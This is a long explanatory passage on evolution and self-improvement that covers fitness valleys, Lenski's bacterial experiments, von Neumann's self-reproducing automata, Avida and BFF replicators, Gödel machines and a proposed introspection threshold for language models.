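Waiting for both mutations to occur in the same birth would take about 100 times as long. The intermediate type would almost certainly never take over first, because a harmful mutation's chance of taking over so large a population is below 10<sup>−8,000</sup>.

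| Valley | Average time to cross |
|---|---|
| One intermediate, no cost | 1,700 generations |
| One intermediate, 1% cost | 57,000 generations |
| One intermediate, 10% cost | 570,000 generations |
| Two intermediates in a fixed order, 1% cost each | 570 million generations |

A valley ten times deeper takes ten times longer to cross, but adding one more intermediate makes the crossing 10,000 times slower. The Metropolis algorithm, by contrast, is slowed more by depth than by extra intermediates, because it holds only one candidate and has to accept each loss in full. A population can keep its best genotype while a few members explore the valley.

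Daniel Weinreich and Lin Chao argued in 2005 that large natural populations probably escape from peaks quickly in this way. But the mutation rate in the example is high. For *E. coli*, Papkou and colleagues use a rate of 2.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per DNA letter per generation and a population of 100 million. With these figures, crossing the same valley by two particular mutations would take more than ten billion generations. Many different pairs of mutations may lead off a real peak, which would shorten the wait, but escapes were still rare in Papkou and colleagues' simulations.

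*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* compares population sizes on eight measured landscapes. Larger populations generally reached higher fitness early on, but on two of the landscapes an intermediate size did noticeably better. Chance has more influence in small populations, so a harmful mutation sometimes spreads through one and moves it to a different slope.

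### Bacteria that learned to use citrate

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and began growing them in flasks of solution containing sugar and citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations no population gained the ability to do so. By generation 31,500, one population had gained it, and its numbers rose sharply.

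Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in 2008. The ability might require one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that works only after certain earlier ones. They had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could restart evolution from different points in the population's history. If the first explanation were right, early and late samples should be equally likely to evolve the ability.

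No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, so at least one enabling mutation must have arisen by about generation 20,000. This mutation did not raise the general mutation rate.

How much the earlier mutations matter depends on the conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew ordinary *E. coli* with little food other than citrate. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. Lenski's flasks always contained sugar, so bacteria that used citrate only weakly had less of an advantage there.

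The citrate experiment is not clear evidence of a valley crossing, because the population was still gaining fitness before the change and so was not stuck on a peak. Mutations that spread for other reasons, or by chance, had brought a new ability within reach. A search that went back to the ancestor after every failure would have lost those mutations.

### A mutation process that improved

Random mutation and selection are the improver in evolution. Genes affect the mutation rate, so part of the improver can itself evolve. Some of Lenski's populations became hypermutators, with mutation rates far above the ancestor's, and the rate in one of them later fell. According to the LTEE, the experiment's website, a hypermutator that halves its mutation rate avoids half the harm from the extra mutations but can still produce 50 times as many beneficial ones as a strain that returns to the ancestral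 rate.

Selection does not usually produce the mutation rate that is best for long-term progress. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful immediately, while the benefit of crossing a fitness valley comes much later. According to *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, mutation rates on rugged landscapes typically evolve to low values, and engineers who let their algorithms evolve their own rates had the same trouble on complex problems.

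In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) selected lines of bacteria for their ability to evolve back and forth between two forms. The bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, can mutate between a form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, and a form that does not. Each line had to switch forms repeatedly, and at every switch the researchers started the next culture from a single colony of the new form. If a line failed to produce that form in time, it died out and a copy of a surviving line took its place.

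The experiment had four groups of eight lines. In two groups, lines with mutation rates over 300 times the normal level took over, and a third group died out. In the fourth, a more precise mechanism evolved, and a line's chance of extinction at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent. At these rates, its chance of surviving ten switches rises from about 5 to 35 per cent.

The mechanism relied on a stretch of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC, in a gene that regulates cellulose production. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters shifts everything after it and disables the gene. Removing the copy restores the gene, as does adding two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences are prone to copying errors, so each added copy made the next switch more likely. With five extra copies, this gene had such errors at about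 10,000 times the original rate, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome stayed normal.

The steps that led there came from ordinary selection within each culture. Before the repeat became important, the gene had acquired 24 mutations, each of which produced the form needed at the time. Several also made the cell read the gene more often, which happened to make copying errors in it more likely. But selection within a culture favours whichever cells grow best at the moment, regardless of how they reached the required form. A line that switched by breaking a gene beyond repair could grow just as well and then fail at the next switch.

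Selection between lines removed those dead ends and copied the lines that could switch again. Barnett and colleagues calculated that all four groups would have died out early if surviving lines had not replaced lost ones. In a follow-up with smaller cultures and only 24 hours per switch, every line that made its first switch by losing the extra copy failed to make the second. The lines that survived to the end had an average of eight extra copies.

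In this experiment the improver itself got better, because later switches came more easily than earlier ones. Switches made through the repeat were also more than three times as likely to come with additional mutations, some of which were beneficial. However, the bacteria mainly got better at moving between two forms they had already found many times. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived, but note that bacteria facing an immune system may undergo similar selection. The experimenters set the rule that decided which lines survived, and it did not evolve.

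### Peaks that take too long to reach

Most of this work assumes that populations reach a peak fairly quickly and then have to escape it. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) argues that on some landscapes a population cannot reach even a local peak in a feasible time.

A landscape with a single peak can still contain a very long uphill path. Give the eight three-bit strings the scores 0 to 7 in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The peak, 100, is one bit flip from 000, but a climber that always takes the smallest available improvement takes seven steps from 000 and visits all eight strings. With *n* bits, the same construction gives a path of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 steps.

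A population that always adopts the fittest available mutant can still take a huge number of steps to reach a peak. Kaznatcheev constructed single-peaked landscapes on which such a population needs 14 steps with six sites and about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> with 120. At one step per second, the longer climb would take 73 billion years, although a path of at most 120 steps exists.

The result is stronger for landscapes with valleys. Kaznatcheev's earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), shows that on some NK landscapes every rising path from certain starting points is exponentially long, so even a perfect choice of mutations would not reach a peak quickly. If the hardest problems in PLS have no fast solution, as most specialists believe, then no evolutionary process, including those that use recombination or cross valleys, can reliably find a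 local peak on all NK landscapes with *K* = 2.

Kaznatcheev suggests this could explain why fitness in Lenski's populations has kept rising for tens of thousands of generations in a constant environment. Such a population always has a helpful mutation available, so it is not trapped, but its gains keep shrinking. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) had already shown in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that, on many landscapes, finding a sequence with a new function can take time exponential in the sequence's length, even where broad slopes lead towards it.

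The main objection is that these are worst cases. Kaznatcheev agrees that the theory does not show how common such landscapes are in nature, and leaves that question to experiments. Measurements in yeast are mixed. Tests of 981 single mutations in one gene found none that improved it, while tests of 207 in another found two that clearly did. The short walks on the DHFR landscape do not settle the question either, because nine DNA letters are too few to show how climbing time grows with length.

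Simple interactions between genes can also guarantee a short climb. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes an earlier proof for landscapes of *n* two-state sites that interact in pairs. If the links between sites form a tree, without loops, no rising path has more than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, which is 7,260 for 120 sites.

Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez extend this to a larger class of landscapes, in which the best state of each site depends only on sites that come before it in some order. A climber that picks improvements at random is efficient on all of these landscapes, because the earlier sites settle first and the later ones can then settle too. Always taking the largest improvement can still require exponentially many steps. A self-improving system that always adopts the best available change may therefore progress much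 more slowly than one that picks improvements at random.

To cross a narrow fitness valley, a bacterial population needs only copying with occasional errors, competition, and enough individuals to keep some worse variants alive for a while. To improve their own mutation process, Barnett and colleagues' bacteria also needed a recurring challenge and a second round of selection among lineages, based on what their descendants could do.

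## Self-reproducing automata and digital organisms

The bacteria in Barnett and colleagues' experiment could already copy themselves at the start, and each carried millions of letters of DNA. Other researchers build self-copying systems from scratch and ask how small one can be and still give rise to something more complex than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this question in his 1949 lectures, which Arthur Burks later edited into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

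### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann began with two observations that seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become much more complicated.

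He concluded that both can be true, depending on whether the machine is below or above the critical size that Yampolskiy quotes. Below that size, machines build things less complex than themselves, as machine tools do, but above it a machine can build others that are as complex as itself or more so, and the process "can become explosive". By complexity he meant how difficult and involved an object's activities can be, but he thought the claim would hold even if complexity were measured crudely by counting parts.

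Von Neumann guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions, but admitted he had no good estimate. He was assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part, such as rigid bars, muscles and units that pass on signals, and he warned that the number depends on which parts are chosen. If whole organisms counted as parts, the problem would disappear, because the parts would already do what the theory was meant to explain.

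### A description that is both followed and copied

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has three working parts and a description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set out the design as the model for a similar threshold that they propose for language models. The constructor *A* builds any machine from a description of it, using loose parts from its surroundings. The copier *B* duplicates descriptions, and the controller *C* runs the other two in order. The description, *φ*(*A* + *B* + *C*), covers all three. Reproduction then takes three steps:

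1. The controller has the copier make two copies of the description.
2. The constructor follows one copy, using it up, and builds a new *A* + *B* + *C*.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The copier duplicates the symbols in the description without interpreting them. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need another inside it, and so on without end.

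The same arrangement allows mutations to be inherited. Suppose the machine has an extra part *D*, a gripper with two fingers, which the description also covers. If an accident adds a third finger to the gripper itself, the offspring will still have two, because the constructor works from the description, not the parent's body. If an accident instead changes the description to specify three fingers, the parent stays as it was, but all its descendants have three fingers and carry the altered description.

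Most errors in the descriptions of *A*, *B* or *C* produce sterile offspring, but errors in that of *D* leave reproduction intact, so selection can keep the useful ones. Cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann worked out this logic before anyone knew DNA's structure.

### Reproduction without improvement

Reproduction alone requires much less. In 1984, Christopher Langton designed a small self-reproducing pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together according to the states of their neighbours. Langton's grid has eight states, and his pattern is a loop of 86 cells with a short arm. Signals circulate in the loop and pass into the arm, making it grow and turn left. The arm eventually closes on itself to form a second loop, which contains the same signals and breaks away. The cycle takes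 151 steps.

The loop both follows its signals as instructions and copies them, as von Neumann's design requires. But its constructor can only extend and turn an arm. The rules of the grid produce no variation, so the copies that spread across it are identical to the first loop and none improves on it.

Adding variation is not enough either. Hiroki Sayama later changed the rules so that collisions between loops produced variants. The loops evolved, but mostly towards smaller sizes, because small loops reproduce faster. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory had seen the same thing in 1967 with RNA molecules that an enzyme copied in a test tube. The experiment selected only for fast copying, and the molecules lost about five sixths of their length.

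The ability to compute does not guarantee the ability to reproduce. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a cellular automaton that can run any computation but provably cannot sustain self-replication beyond trivial copying. Its computing units move along a row of cells and mark each cell they leave with an arrow. A unit halts if it comes close to another unit or enters a cell that another has marked. No information passes between units, so none can produce a working copy.

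Cotler and colleagues also proved that a stronger property is sufficient. An automaton that can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, region by region, can support self-replicating patterns that also compute. A single row of cells can support such patterns if each cell has enough states, so von Neumann's two-dimensional grid is not necessary.

### Eigen's error threshold

A description can accumulate improvements only if copying preserves them. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how long a sequence can be before copying errors destroy it faster than selection can restore it. Suppose copying gets each symbol wrong with probability *u*, so that a sequence of *L* symbols is copied perfectly with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If the best sequence reproduces *σ* times as fast as all the others, it persists only if

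$$\sigma (1-u)^L > 1, \quad \text{or approximately} \quad L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and a tenfold advantage, the limit is 2.303/0.01, or about 230 symbols. The model also gives the share of the population that the best sequence holds in the long run, ignoring the rare errors that recreate it:

| Length in symbols | Chance of a perfect copy | Perfect copies, relative to the others' reproduction | Long-run share |
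|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 89% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.3 | 4% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.5 | none |

At 300 symbols, the best sequence still reproduces ten times as fast as its competitors, but so few of its copies are perfect that it disappears.

A larger advantage does little to raise the limit. A hundredfold advantage raises it only to about 460 symbols, whereas reducing the error rate to 0.001 raises it to about 2,300. But accurate copying needs machinery, and the instructions for that machinery take up symbols. The gene for DHFR, a fairly small enzyme, has nearly 480 letters, twice the limit in the first example. A system that copies badly may therefore be unable to keep the instructions for copying better, a difficulty known as Eigen's paradox.

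The model assumes that any error removes the whole advantage. If half the symbols could change without effect, a sequence of about 460 symbols could persist at the original error rate. The limit therefore applies to the number of symbols that matter, and the whole sequence can be longer.

### A complex function in Avida

Avida is a software platform in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) describes a setting in which a program can earn extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on numbers it receives. The simplest functions double its processor time, and the hardest, Equals, multiplies it by 32. Equals compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever they agree.

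Avida's only built-in logic instruction is NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Equals requires at least five NAND operations. For inputs *a* and *b*, a program can compute

1. *c* = *a* NAND *b*
2. *d* = *a* NAND *c*
3. *e* = *b* NAND *c*
4. *f* = *d* NAND *e*, which is 1 if the inputs differ
5. *f* NAND *f*, which is 1 if they agree.

The first and fourth results are themselves functions that earn a reward if the program outputs them.

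In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami started 50 populations from a hand-written program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The most complex function, Equals, evolved in 23 of them. They then ran 50 more populations in which only Equals earned a reward, and it evolved in none. Without rewards for the simpler functions, a program that had evolved several of them had no advantage over one that had evolved none.

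Equals could still evolve when Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for any one simpler function, so no single one was essential. But they had chosen which functions to reward, and these happened to include useful steps towards Equals, the hardest function. The experiment shows that evolution can build a complex function when the evaluator rewards enough of the steps, but not where such an evaluator would come from.

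Even with those rewards, fitness sometimes fell along the way. Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestry of the first program to perform Equals in one population and found 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half, and one of these came immediately before the step that produced Equals. When they reversed that mutation in the successful program, it could no longer perform Equals.

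A single ancestry cannot show whether harmful mutations speed up evolution in general, since some may have been carried along without helping. Arthur Covert and colleagues tested this in 2013 by comparing ordinary Avida populations with ones in which the software blocked every harmful mutation. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness in the long run because some harmful mutations let them cross fitness valleys that the other populations could not. The benefit shrank or vanished when the mutation rate was much higher or lower.

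### Counting the shortest replicators

Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random Avida programs of length 15 and found 58 that could copy themselves. Researchers had usually started Avida with hand-written programs because they assumed that nobody would find a self-copying program by chance. Avida has 26 instructions, so there are about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> programs of length 15. If only one of them could copy itself, finding it would take about 50,000 years at a billion programs per second.

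C G and colleagues then tested every program of eight instructions, about 209 billion, and found 914 that could copy themselves. They also tested all eight billion programs of seven instructions and found none that could, and earlier searches had ruled out lengths five and six. Eight instructions is therefore the shortest length at which a program can copy itself in this version of Avida.

About one in 230 million programs of length eight is a replicator, compared with about one in 17 million of length 15. The essential instructions can be arranged in more ways in a longer program, so a random program is more likely to be a replicator. If the sample of length-15 programs was representative, there are nearly 100 trillion replicators of that length.

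The 914 programs form 41 clusters. A program can move within a cluster by single mutations and remain a replicator throughout, but it cannot reach another cluster this way. Twenty of the clusters contain only one program, while the four largest contain almost three quarters of the replicators. C G and colleagues suggest that routes between clusters may open once programs can grow longer, which would be another case of extra dimensions making escape possible.

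All 914 replicators contain the three instructions that copy an instruction, allocate memory for an offspring and split the offspring off. These built-in instructions therefore do much of what von Neumann wanted his machine to do with simple parts. Adami and LaBar note that if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in", replicators would be very easy to find. The minimum of eight instructions is exact, but we can infer little from it about von Neumann's guess of millions of parts.

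### Replicators from random programs

Random programs can also produce replicators by acting on one another. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated soup with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a simple language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs into single strings, ran them and split them again, so either program could overwrite the other. Although the system had no objective, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

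Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22 per cent of runs of that length when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one working replicator at the start. This suggests that the starting programs rarely included a replicator by luck. Takeovers were about as common when they switched off random mutation. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

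Two years later, a group at Google that included several of the same researchers revised this conclusion. The original experiments had detected replicators only after they took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests each program directly, and compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
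|---|---|
| Interacting programs in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, bytes as common as those the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

By these counts, the last method needed about 53 times fewer programs than the soup, although the paper's text puts the difference at 25 times. The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for a program to start reading and writing exactly 64 positions apart, the length of one program, so each byte lands in the right place in the copy.

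This comparison favours random generation because Knierim and colleagues used their knowledge of the language to choose the bytes. The soup was about six times faster than random generation without that knowledge. It was also much faster than a process that kept its programs and changed 1 per cent of their bytes at a time, with all byte values equally likely. That process had to test 440 million programs, but only 990,000 with the best choice of bytes. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the advantage came from knowledge built into the search.

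Programs must still interact for a replicator to take over, because a program that never meets another cannot spread. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators form in the soup when smaller copied pieces combine into larger ones. When they restricted this kind of assembly, replicators still appeared, with only a modest delay under most limits, but did not take over.

The programming language strongly affects whether replicators appear. In a version of the language Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes. No replicator arose by chance in SUBLEQ, or in a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator. The probability that 25 random bytes match a particular string is about 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>, though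 other strings may also replicate. Replicators planted in either version often took over, so both languages could sustain replicators that the search was unlikely to find.

### Copying, evolving and evolving without end

A program that can copy itself may still be unable to evolve new abilities. C G and colleagues let each of their 914 replicators evolve in ten separate populations, with rewards for the nine logic functions. Almost all of the replicators became fitter, but they fell into two types. About three quarters used an instruction that checks what the program has just copied, and these tended to grow longer and gain functions. The rest used a jump of a stored length. The reported results show no gain of functions in this second group, although the researchers write in their discussion only that most of these populations failed.

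In Avida, eight instructions are enough for a program to copy itself and evolve new functions, but only if it uses the right copying method. No eight-instruction program with the other method could switch to it through single mutations without changing length or losing the ability to copy itself. If a world began with such a program, its descendants might keep getting faster at copying without ever gaining a function. Competition can prevent this if many replicators appear at once. When C G and colleagues put all 914 eight-instruction replicators in one population, the eventual winners descended from three closely related programs with the right method in about 65 per cent of 200 runs.

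The ranking may depend on whether programs can grow. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015) fixed program length at 15 instructions and found a trade-off in how well the two types could evolve. C G and colleagues found no such trade-off when they let programs grow.

Something similar happens in soups of random programs. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, early replicators copied themselves by pushing values onto a stack. Later ones often replaced them by using a better method, an instruction that copies whole blocks of memory. On the related 8080 processor, the replicators were simple repetitions of two bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw more elaborate replicators with a loop there, perhaps because the simple ones already worked well.

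Nobody has measured the minimum complexity a system needs to evolve without end. Avida rewards only nine functions, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity can arise in their soups. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the BFF soup runs on a fixed interpreter, which its programs cannot change, although they can change each other. No finite experiment could show that complexity would keep rising forever, though a longer one could show that it was still rising.

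Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine that its parts allow and a description can specify, which removes one limit on self-improvement. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted his machines to perform other useful tasks as well as reproduce, with the tasks becoming more complex as the machines evolved. But even if a constructor can build a better machine, something must favor the steps that lead to it. Lenski and colleagues favored such steps by rewarding simpler functions, and even then fewer than half of their populations reached Equals.

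## The Gödel machine and programs that describe themselves

Von Neumann's machine copies and follows its description, but it cannot work out whether a change to that description would be an improvement. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

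### How the machine works

The Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning method, deals with the outside world. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole machine, including the proof searcher itself. The objective is expected utility, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

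The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write into the initial code. There are six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each operation and the value of each reward.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply the rules of probability, arithmetic and text handling.
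- Initial-state axioms list what the memory contains at the start, including the program itself.
- Utility axioms define the objective.

The search then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs a short program, called a proof technique, that writes a proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom, a valid consequence of earlier lines or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so the proof cannot contain an invalid step.
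2. The proof technique also proposes some code, the switch program, that would rewrite the machine.
3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 1),\ \text{Env}(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 0),\ \text{Env}(t_1)]$$

4. If it does, and there is still time before *t*<sub>1</sub>, the machine hands control to the switch program just after *t*<sub>1</sub>.

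Here *u* is expected utility, *s* is the contents of memory and Env is the state of the world. Setting the switchbit to 1 runs the switch program, while leaving it at 0 keeps the present code running and searching for other rewrites.

The machine only has to prove which side is larger, without calculating either one. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than it takes to install the new version, whatever the total reward turns out to be.

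### Why Schmidhuber claims there are no local maxima

A hill climber takes any change that improves on its current version, even if the change leads to a dead end. Suppose a machine will run for 100 hours and earns one point an hour. A rewrite that earns two points an hour but deletes the proof searcher would give a total of 200. If the machine kept searching instead, it would find a rewrite after ten hours that earns five points an hour, for a total of 460. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, even though that rewrite doubles the points earned per hour. If the first rewrite kept the searcher running at the same speed, the total would be 470 and the theorem would be true.

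Schmidhuber's proof of global optimality rests on this comparison between switching to a rewrite and not switching. The option of not switching includes every rewrite that the present searcher would find later, so a proof that switching is better also shows that it is better than waiting for any of those rewrites. A rewrite must also be good for all the later rewrites it affects, so the machine needs no separate supervisor to judge how it changes its own methods.

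Valleys do not in themselves stop the Gödel machine, because its possible rewrites include every program that fits in memory. It can also accept a temporary loss. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine with a life of 100 years spends ten of them building faster hardware, after proving that this will increase its total reward.

However, the guarantee is weaker than the word "global" suggests. Each rewrite is guaranteed to be better only than what the current searcher would otherwise do, not better than every possible program. The guarantee also covers only the changes the machine makes. If the searcher finds no proof, the machine keeps its initial program forever, however bad that program is. It is then stuck much like a hill climber at a local optimum, except that the obstacle is a missing proof rather than a valley of worse solutions.

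Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine can miss useful rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the usefulness of a rewrite may be one of them. Other rewrites may have proofs that are too long to find in the time available. Schmidhuber argues that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But people often adopt unproven changes because they pass tests, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine does the same.

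The axioms must also be true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that they are consistent, but a consistent description of the world can be wrong. If an axiom gives a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is really five, the machine may validly derive from it that a fatal rewrite is useful. Probabilistic axioms allow for uncertainty, but the designers still have to choose which possibilities to include.

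### Levin search and the price of the first proof

The searcher tests proof techniques in an order based on a method that Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s. Short techniques get more time than long ones. In phase *i*, the searcher runs each technique of length *ℓ* ≤ *i* bits for up to 2<sup>*i*−*ℓ*</sup> steps, so a technique's limit doubles with each new phase. In phase 10, for example, a four-bit technique gets up to 64 steps and a ten-bit technique gets one.

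A 40-bit technique therefore gets about one part in 2<sup>40</sup> of the search time, so finding it takes about 2<sup>40</sup>, or 1.1 trillion, times as long as running it. If it runs for one second, the search takes about 35,000 years on the same computer, and possibly a few times longer because of rounding and the earlier phases. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text, and each additional bit doubles the search time.

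Theorists still call the method optimal, in the limited sense that this factor does not grow with the size of the problem. Schmidhuber notes that such constant factors are typically far above 10<sup>1000</sup>. Unlike a fixed Levin search, the Gödel machine could reduce them by rewriting its own searcher. But the original searcher must find the first such rewrite, with no reduction in the constant factor.

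Later proofs may take less time to find. In one version of the machine, the searcher saves each successful technique and spends half its time on techniques that begin with the latest one. If the first technique is 40 bits long and the second proof needs those bits plus ten new ones, finding that proof takes roughly 2,000 times the longer technique's running time, compared with about a quadrillion times if the first technique had not been saved.

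### Recursive gain

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, turns this kind of saving into a definition. A system has positive recursive gain if the successor it helps to build needs less work for another improvement of similar size, or can make a bigger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each successor to the next. (Burtsev uses the same term for the quantity *a* in his ratio.)

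Sunehag illustrates how information replaces work with a search for a single correct string of *n* bits. The system knows the first *λ* bits and tests every way of completing them, in order. If the correct string comes last, the number of tests is

$$2^{\,n-\lambda}$$

If none of the 40 bits are known, the number of tests is 1.1 trillion. Knowing ten bits reduces it to 1.1 billion, and knowing 20 reduces it to about a million. In Sunehag's example the bits come from outside the system, but a system that had kept them from earlier work would save just as many tests.

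Harder problems can cancel the saving. If each improvement requires 20 more bits than the last and experience supplies only 10 of them, the work still grows about a thousandfold with each improvement.

Faster progress is not evidence of recursive gain either. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up even as comparable improvements take more and more work, if people and computers are added quickly enough. The test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is whether, with such inputs held fixed, the efficiency of AI algorithms grows at a higher rate when it is already higher. The paper estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms suggest that this condition is not met without additional feedback loops.

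### The introspection threshold

The Gödel machine starts with a complete description of itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system must have such a description and be able to simulate itself before it can keep improving without outside help. They call this requirement the introspection threshold.

Their starting point is a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Take any rule *f* that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. Kleene's second recursion theorem says that some program *e* behaves exactly like the program *f*(*e*):

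$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

This means that a program can work with its own text without a copy from outside. An English sentence can do something similar:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence again. The words appear once as an instruction and once as text to copy, and von Neumann used his machine's description in the same two ways.

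Zhang and colleagues build their self-improving program from three parts. A simulator runs a given program for at most *T* steps and records what happens. An evaluator scores the record, and a modifier uses the score to write a new program. *T* is necessary because some programs never stop, and Kleene's theorem requires the rule to finish. Applying the theorem to the three parts in sequence yields a program that simulates and scores itself, then outputs a new version that can do the same.

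To compare this program with existing AI, they list four functional properties:

- Self-modelling: the system builds a model of its own computation.
- Self-simulation: it runs the model on hypothetical inputs to predict its own behaviour.
- Self-evaluation: it compares the predictions with what actually happens.
- Self-modification: it changes its own operation to reduce the differences.

They conjecture that, within the formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture. They do not claim that the architecture is enough for steady improvement, which also depends on the evaluator and the modifier.

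### What the proofs establish

The appendices contain five main theorems, which support less than the idea of a threshold suggests.

The first theorem is that a program with this architecture can turn into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. Its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in turn, so it shows nothing about improvement. The proof also doesn't establish the theorem as stated. Under the paper's definitions, the evaluator and modifier that a program stores determine its next version, so each program has only one possible sequence of versions. A program whose modifier returns every text unchanged never changes. The proof replaces the program's modifier with whichever one is needed, so it shows only that each program can be reached with some modifier.

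The second theorem concerns systems that can write anything anywhere in their own code without changing the rest. To make an edit that changes nothing, such a system must reproduce all its code, so it must have a complete description of itself. A finite text cannot contain a literal copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must generate the description, as the English sentence does.

This argument assumes that the system receives none of its code from outside, so it does not apply to a program that reads its own source file from a disk, unless the disk and the operating system count as parts of the program. The theorem also assumes that the system calculates each change itself, which excludes random mutation. Random mutation and selection made Barnett and colleagues' bacteria better at switching forms without the bacteria simulating themselves, so self-improvement in the broad sense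 does not require introspection. Zhang and colleagues place undirected change on the degenerative side of von Neumann's threshold, but in von Neumann's design, machines evolve through accidental changes to the description.

The third theorem applies Henry Rice's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No evaluator can therefore correctly judge every possible successor. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging only the first *T* steps, but a successor that works for *T* steps and then fails would pass.

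The last two theorems show that the introspective program can be equivalent to a Gödel machine and share its optimality guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show this by replacing the evaluator with a check for the target theorem and the modifier with a proof searcher. The guarantee therefore covers only introspective programs built as Gödel machines.

The claims that systems below the threshold get worse and that systems above it keep getting better are based on the analogy with von Neumann's automata. None of the theorems shows either one.

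### Do language models fall short?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current language models have only fragments of the four properties, which they call quasi-introspection. The studies they review have conflicting results on whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider could not learn. In 2025 Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. The same year, Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found that they predicted their own grammatical judgements no better than a similar model would.

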